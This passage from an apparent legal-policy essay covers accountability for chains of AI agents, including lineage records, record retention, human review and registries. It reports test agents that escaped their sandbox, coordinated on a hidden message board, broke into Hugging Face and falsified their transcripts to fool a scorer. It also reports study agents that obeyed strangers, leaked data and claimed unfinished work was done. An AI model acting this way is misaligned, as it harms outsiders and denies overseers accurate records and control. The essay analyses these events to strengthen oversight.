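| A $50,000 monthly limit | A fixed share, such as $8,000 | Authority to charge the agreed price for one job, from A's share | What remains of this month's limit, and $50,000 a month after approval |
| Access to supplier accounts | Only the accounts for its own task | None, unless the job requires it | Access to finish open orders at first, and the rest after review |
| A bar on one supplier | The same bar | The same bar when working for the freight company | The same bar |
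| Access to company records | Only the records for its task | A copy of the necessary details | A's memory, after someone corrects known errors |
| Permission to create subagents | None by default | None from the freight company, though its owner may allow it | None until D has completed a trial |
| Permission to hire other agents | None by default | None at the freight company's expense without new approval | None until D has completed a trial |

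The subset rule applies to C only when C acts for the freight company. C's owner may have given it access to a customs database that A has never used, and C doesn't lose that access by accepting a job from A. C may also keep buying from the barred supplier for its other clients. The freight company needs to put the bar in its contract with C's owner and also block payments to that supplier from its own account, because the contract alone can't stop a payment.

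D should get only what remains of the original $50,000. Suppose it takes over on 18 March, when A and its subagents have spent $31,000. The company owes $6,000 for C's current job, and nobody knows whether another $4,000 payment went through. D can spend $50,000 − $31,000 − $6,000 − $4,000 = $9,000 on new orders before April. If the bank confirms that the $4,000 payment failed and can't go through later, D can spend $13,000.

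Even these limits would not stop a slow loss. If A sent $50,000 to the wrong account every month, the loss would reach $200,000 in four months without any agent exceeding its limit.

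## Monitoring and records along a line of agents

A slow loss within the spending limit continues until someone checks where the money went. The freight company then has to find out which agent made the payments, and that agent may no longer exist. Suppose a different subagent made a payment on the first of each month from January to April, and the company noticed on 15 April. Claude Code deletes subagent transcripts after 30 days by default, so only the April transcript would remain.

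### Why the legal tests need evidence

Every test for succession or delegation depends on facts about the past. To decide whether agent D took over agent A's work, a court needs to know what memory and accounts D received. To decide whether the freight company was evading a ban, it needs to know when someone ordered D and why the ban was not transferred to D with everything else. If a subagent overspent, the court needs the instructions that A gave it. Without records, the claimant will usually lose, because claimants normally have to prove their case.

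Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them. A company whose software deletes transcripts every month, before anyone has reason to expect a lawsuit, is unlikely to be penalised under this rule. A law, contract or insurance policy would therefore have to require companies in advance to keep such records.

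### What a lineage record should contain

A *lineage record* is a log of which agent created, hired, copied or replaced which, when, and on whose authority. No law seems to prescribe its contents. The tests in the earlier sections suggest seven fields, shown here with sample entries for agent D:

| Field | Entry for agent D | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | The purchasing manager started D on 4 March to replace A | Whether D is a successor, a copy or a subagent |
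| Authority | The manager's approval to spend what remains of $50,000 this month | Whether D exceeded its limit, and who set it |
| Model version | The model's name and version, and the version of D's instructions | Whether D could have the same fault as A |
| Inherited memory | A's full memory as of 3 March, and a shared folder of supplier notes | Whether D received the wrong bank details |
| Restrictions | No dealings with one supplier, because A misread its invoices | Whether the ban applies to D, and what would end it |
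| Handoffs | Nine open orders from A, and one $6,000 job given to agent C | Which agent had the task when it went wrong |
| End | Still running. (A's entry: stopped 4 March, credentials revoked, memory kept) | Where to look for evidence |

The restrictions field should also list any restriction that did not pass to the new agent, with the reason and the name of whoever removed it. Software could then find a missing restriction by comparing the old agent's list with the new one's.

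The software that starts agents should write each entry before the new agent can act. The parent agent shouldn't write it, because its own mistakes may be what is in dispute.

### Who should keep the record, and for how long

The deployer is best placed to keep the record, since it knows what authority it gave. When agent A hires agent C, each company can keep its own half of the record and both can sign the handoff, so neither has to show the other its agent's memory. A copy should also be stored where no agent can change it. If the freight company sells its business and closes, the buyer should receive the record, and an insurer or other outsider should hold a second copy in case the buyer wants to get rid of it.

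The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which is too short for many lawsuits. A claimant generally has four years to sue for breach of a written contract in California and six in New York, so it would be safer to keep the lineage record for seven years after the agent stops operating.

Such records need not be expensive to store. If each entry takes up two kilobytes and a company starts 1,000 agents a day, a year of entries comes to about 730 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Full transcripts are much larger and contain more private information. A company could delete them after a year, but if an incident occurs, it should keep the transcripts of every related agent. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general directed OpenAI in August 2026 to preserve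 everything about the attack on Hugging Face, but such a directive can't recover records a company has already deleted.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports.

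Most of the known facts come from two reports published in August, OpenAI's own technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote the second with a researcher from Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment apart from about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the seven questions with them, and could remove non-public information from their report.

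OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and it meant to isolate the agents from the internet. Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since 198 had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in a service that supplied them with software.

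Between 11 and 13 July, agents that had escaped the test environment broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI thinks they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

OpenAI admits that it had earlier warnings:

- *26 May.* Around this date, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
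- *27 June.* A security alert led staff to a test whose agents were using the message board. The staff on call advised that stopping the test was not necessary.
- *5 July.* After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software service. OpenAI replaced the service and resumed the tests two days later.
- *19 July.* Another alert led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day.

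Monitoring was therefore only part of the problem. In June a monitoring tool worked and people reviewed what it found, but the test continued. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages at the time.

### Direction without creation

OpenAI's tests launched the tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were not a parent agent and its subagents. OpenAI's models can start subagents with an official tool, but these agents had separate tasks and found one another by other means.

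Some agents directed others. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent, which had the same task but a larger budget and referred to the first as "my predecessor". The newer agent sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Other agents led the attack, though this coordinator assigned some of that work.

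The coordinator's relationship to the agents is hard to classify under agency law, because it had no authority from OpenAI to appoint anyone and had neither created nor hired the agents. This difficulty hardly matters to an outsider such as Hugging Face, because OpenAI developed the models, deployed the agents and gave them their tasks.

The relationships between agents would matter when deciding which agents to stop and whose transcripts to read. A lineage record that listed only creators would show hundreds of seemingly unrelated test runs. To show how they were connected, the record's handoffs field would have to include every instruction that one agent accepted from another, whether or not it came through official channels.

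The inherited memory field would need to be equally broad. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model regained administrator control of the software service using material that earlier agents had left in the service's storage. The new agents found this material themselves, without anyone copying the earlier agents' memory into them.

### When agents falsify the record

Many of the agents also tried to alter their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them and reject any answer obtained by cheating. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%), METR found clear signs that an agent had made it look as if it ran one command when it had run another. The cases METR found were small tests, and the agents seemed to be trying to deceive the scorer, not people.

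OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that reach its graders or monitors. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. METR also noted that agents had to set up the deception in visible steps, so a careful reader could detect it. Either way, an agent's transcript should not be the only evidence of what it did. For example, the bank's record of a payment is better evidence than agent D's account of it.

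Some evidence disappeared without any deception. Technical resets wiped small parts of many transcripts, and METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board for the week it studied. OpenAI told METR that replacing the software service on 6 July had erased the messages on an earlier board, although OpenAI wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old service's storage.

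### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its claims "on information and belief", meaning the state believes them but has not yet proved them.

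The state has two main legal theories. One is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an activity that endangers the community at large. The other is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safeguards. The two sides agree that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, but differ on much else:

| Issue | OpenAI's position | California's allegation |
|---|---|---|
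| Foreseeability | A "rare and unexpected confluence of events" | Entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment |
| Earlier warnings | With hindsight, some could have led to an earlier response | OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped |
| Discovery | Its own alert on 19 July began the investigation | By its own account, OpenAI knew of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it |
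| Safeguards | It removed some during tests to measure what the models could do | It told the public that it kept strict control of such tests |
| Cooperation | It has worked constructively with the attorney general | It withheld details of other incidents and sent mostly public information |

According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public knows of this admission only through the state's account. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other organisations named in the complaint, including the Wikimedia Foundation.

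OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that he also pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards. The first point has some support, since Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models broke into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But a problem that the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee, so the reply may help California on foreseeability.

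California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits and restore money that people and organisations lost, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court seems to have ruled on any of this yet. The total penalty could depend heavily on what counts as one violation. If each of the 700 agents counted separately, the penalty for the attack would be $1.75 million per defendant, compared with $2,500 if the whole attack counted once. The violations might instead be misleading statements, in which case the number of agents would not affect the penalty.

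### Six agents and twenty researchers

The Hugging Face agents all belonged to one company. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents that dealt with several people at once. They gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who had configured it and could change its permissions. The agents also shared chat servers with other people and, in some cases, with one another. For two weeks, 20 researchers used the agents normally or tried to make them misbehave.

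The paper describes 11 cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed sensitive information and were vulnerable to impersonation. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. Sometimes an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't. One agent that was trying to keep a secret had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program.

Shapira and colleagues use "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions, and conclude that it is unresolved who bears responsibility for such harms. Suppose a stranger persuades agent A to adopt an unsafe habit, and A passes it on to agent C, which then deletes a customer's files. The stranger, the freight company, C's owner and the developers of both models could blame one another. A record of who created each agent would not be enough to establish who was responsible, because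 the harm began with an instruction. The record would also need to show who gave the instruction and whether anyone had checked that person's identity.

The study was designed to find weaknesses, so it can't show how often they occur. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents resisted some attacks, such as a request to help fake an email's sender.

### How many requests a person can review

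Suppose a company runs 40 agents and each asks a person three questions a day. At four minutes each, answering the 120 questions takes eight hours, one employee's whole working day. If each agent also starts five subagents that ask just as often, there are 240 agents and 720 questions, which take 48 hours to answer every day. The company will have to hire five more people or, more likely, accept that nobody reads the questions properly.

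It would be better to send a person only the requests that matter most. If six of the 120 involve a new bank account or an action that nobody can undo, the reviewer can spend 20 minutes on each and finish in two hours. Checking a random tenth of the other 114 would add about 45 minutes. If one of those 114 is bad each day, the reviewer has an 88% chance of finding at least one bad request within 20 working days (1 − 0.9²⁰). But if there is only one bad payment a month, the chance of finding any in four months is 34%. Large payments therefore belong in the first group, even if they go to a familiar supplier.

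Reviewers also need a rule for when they are unsure. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. It expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule might have changed the decision on 27 June. OpenAI also says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack, though it is easier to catch an incident after studying it.

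Companies will want other AI systems to do some of the reviewing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress many leading developers already rely mainly on AI to monitor the models they are testing. As a basic rule, an agent should not be allowed to approve requests from agents it created. If agent A gives a subagent a task and the subagent asks to exceed its limit, A is also trying to finish the task, and A's instructions may have caused the problem. The request should go to a person, or to a reviewer that A neither created nor controls.

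The same reasoning excludes copies of the agent, other subagents of the same parent, and any reviewer that the parent started. Software could enforce this by looking up both agents in the lineage record.

The Hugging Face agents had their own system of holds and vetoes, and sometimes treated approval from the message board as permission. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, received none and went ahead.

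Even investigators find it difficult to review agents independently. METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, a reviewing agent treated a malicious act as less worrying because the other agents had approved it. Using a different developer's model would reduce this risk but might not remove it. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

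### When a predecessor's incidents call for closer watching

If agent A made three wrong payments before D replaced it, the freight company can decide whether to watch D more closely without first settling whether D is legally A's successor. Product liability law makes a similar distinction. Under section 13 of the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on the subject, a firm that buys another's business can be liable for its own failure to warn about the old firm's products, even if it didn't inherit the old firm's liability.

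The buyer must first have a relationship with the old firm's customers from which it may profit, such as a contract to service their machines. A reasonable firm in its position must also have given a warning, which requires that:

- the buyer knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk;
- it can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk;
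- a warning can reach them in time for them to act on it;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

For example, a firm that takes over the servicing of 300 presses and finds reports of a faulty guard in the old maker's files should probably write to the owners. It has their addresses, and a letter costs little but could save someone's hand. The duty has limits, though, and the buyer in *Foster* did not owe it.

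By analogy, a deployer that knows or should know about the old agent's incidents should watch a new agent more closely if the new agent may have received whatever caused them and can cause the same harm. That covers a repair agent that runs on A's model and can pay suppliers, even though it does a different job. If nobody knows the cause, the company should assume that D received it. OpenAI took a similar approach on 25 July, when it stopped training and using the research model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it.

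Closer watching has to end at some point. If A made three mistakes in 600 payments, its error rate was 0.5%. An agent with the same rate would have only about a 5% chance of making 600 correct payments in a row (0.995⁶⁰⁰), so if D does this, the company has fairly good evidence that D makes fewer mistakes. At 200 payments a month, that takes three months. The calculation assumes that mistakes occur independently, which isn't true of a wrong bank detail that causes trouble only when D pays one supplier. The company should correct known errors in the memory instead of waiting for D to repeat them.

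A company that takes over an agent should sometimes warn outsiders too. If a rival of the freight company buys agent A and finds wrong tariff codes in its memory, the freight company's customers may have filed false customs declarations without knowing it. The rival has their names and hopes to keep their business, so section 13 is a close model. The rival should tell them about the wrong codes, whether or not it is liable for the freight company's debts.

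### What a public registry should show

A private record is no help to someone who doesn't know whose agent harmed them. Hugging Face was in this position for several days. A public registry that linked each agent to a responsible person would provide what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. Publishing the whole lineage record, however, would reveal a company's suppliers, prices and plans, and could expose people who run agents at home to harassment.

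Most people who deal with an agent need to know only whether it is registered, whether it is still active and where to send a complaint. The registry could publish those facts under a number and disclose the owner's name only to courts, regulators and people with a credible claim. The deployer would keep the rest of the lineage record and produce it under court order.

Registering every subagent publicly would cost more than it is worth. If each registration cost five cents, a company that starts 1,000 subagents a day would pay $18,250 a year, mostly for agents that exist for a few minutes. Registering only the parent agent seems sufficient if the deployer's own record lists the subagents and everything they send to outsiders carries the parent's registration number.

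It is harder to decide how much of an incident history to publish. The public AI Incident Database already has an entry for the Hugging Face attack, with 12 reports and the alleged developer, deployer and victims. But the database collects published reports, so it is unlikely to list a payment that agent D sent to the wrong tyre dealer. Requiring companies to publish every mistake would fill that gap but give them a reason to look less hard for mistakes. METR acknowledged a similar worry, that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators. A reasonable compromise is to publish incidents that harmed outsiders and let companies report near misses in confidence.

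The people most worth tracing are the least likely to register, so a registry works only if banks, marketplaces and other businesses turn away unregistered agents. Even then, an entry may lead only to a shell company. The Hugging Face agents had a similar problem. After one accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 of them posted cryptographic keys and began to sign messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but nothing connected that agent to a person who could answer for it.
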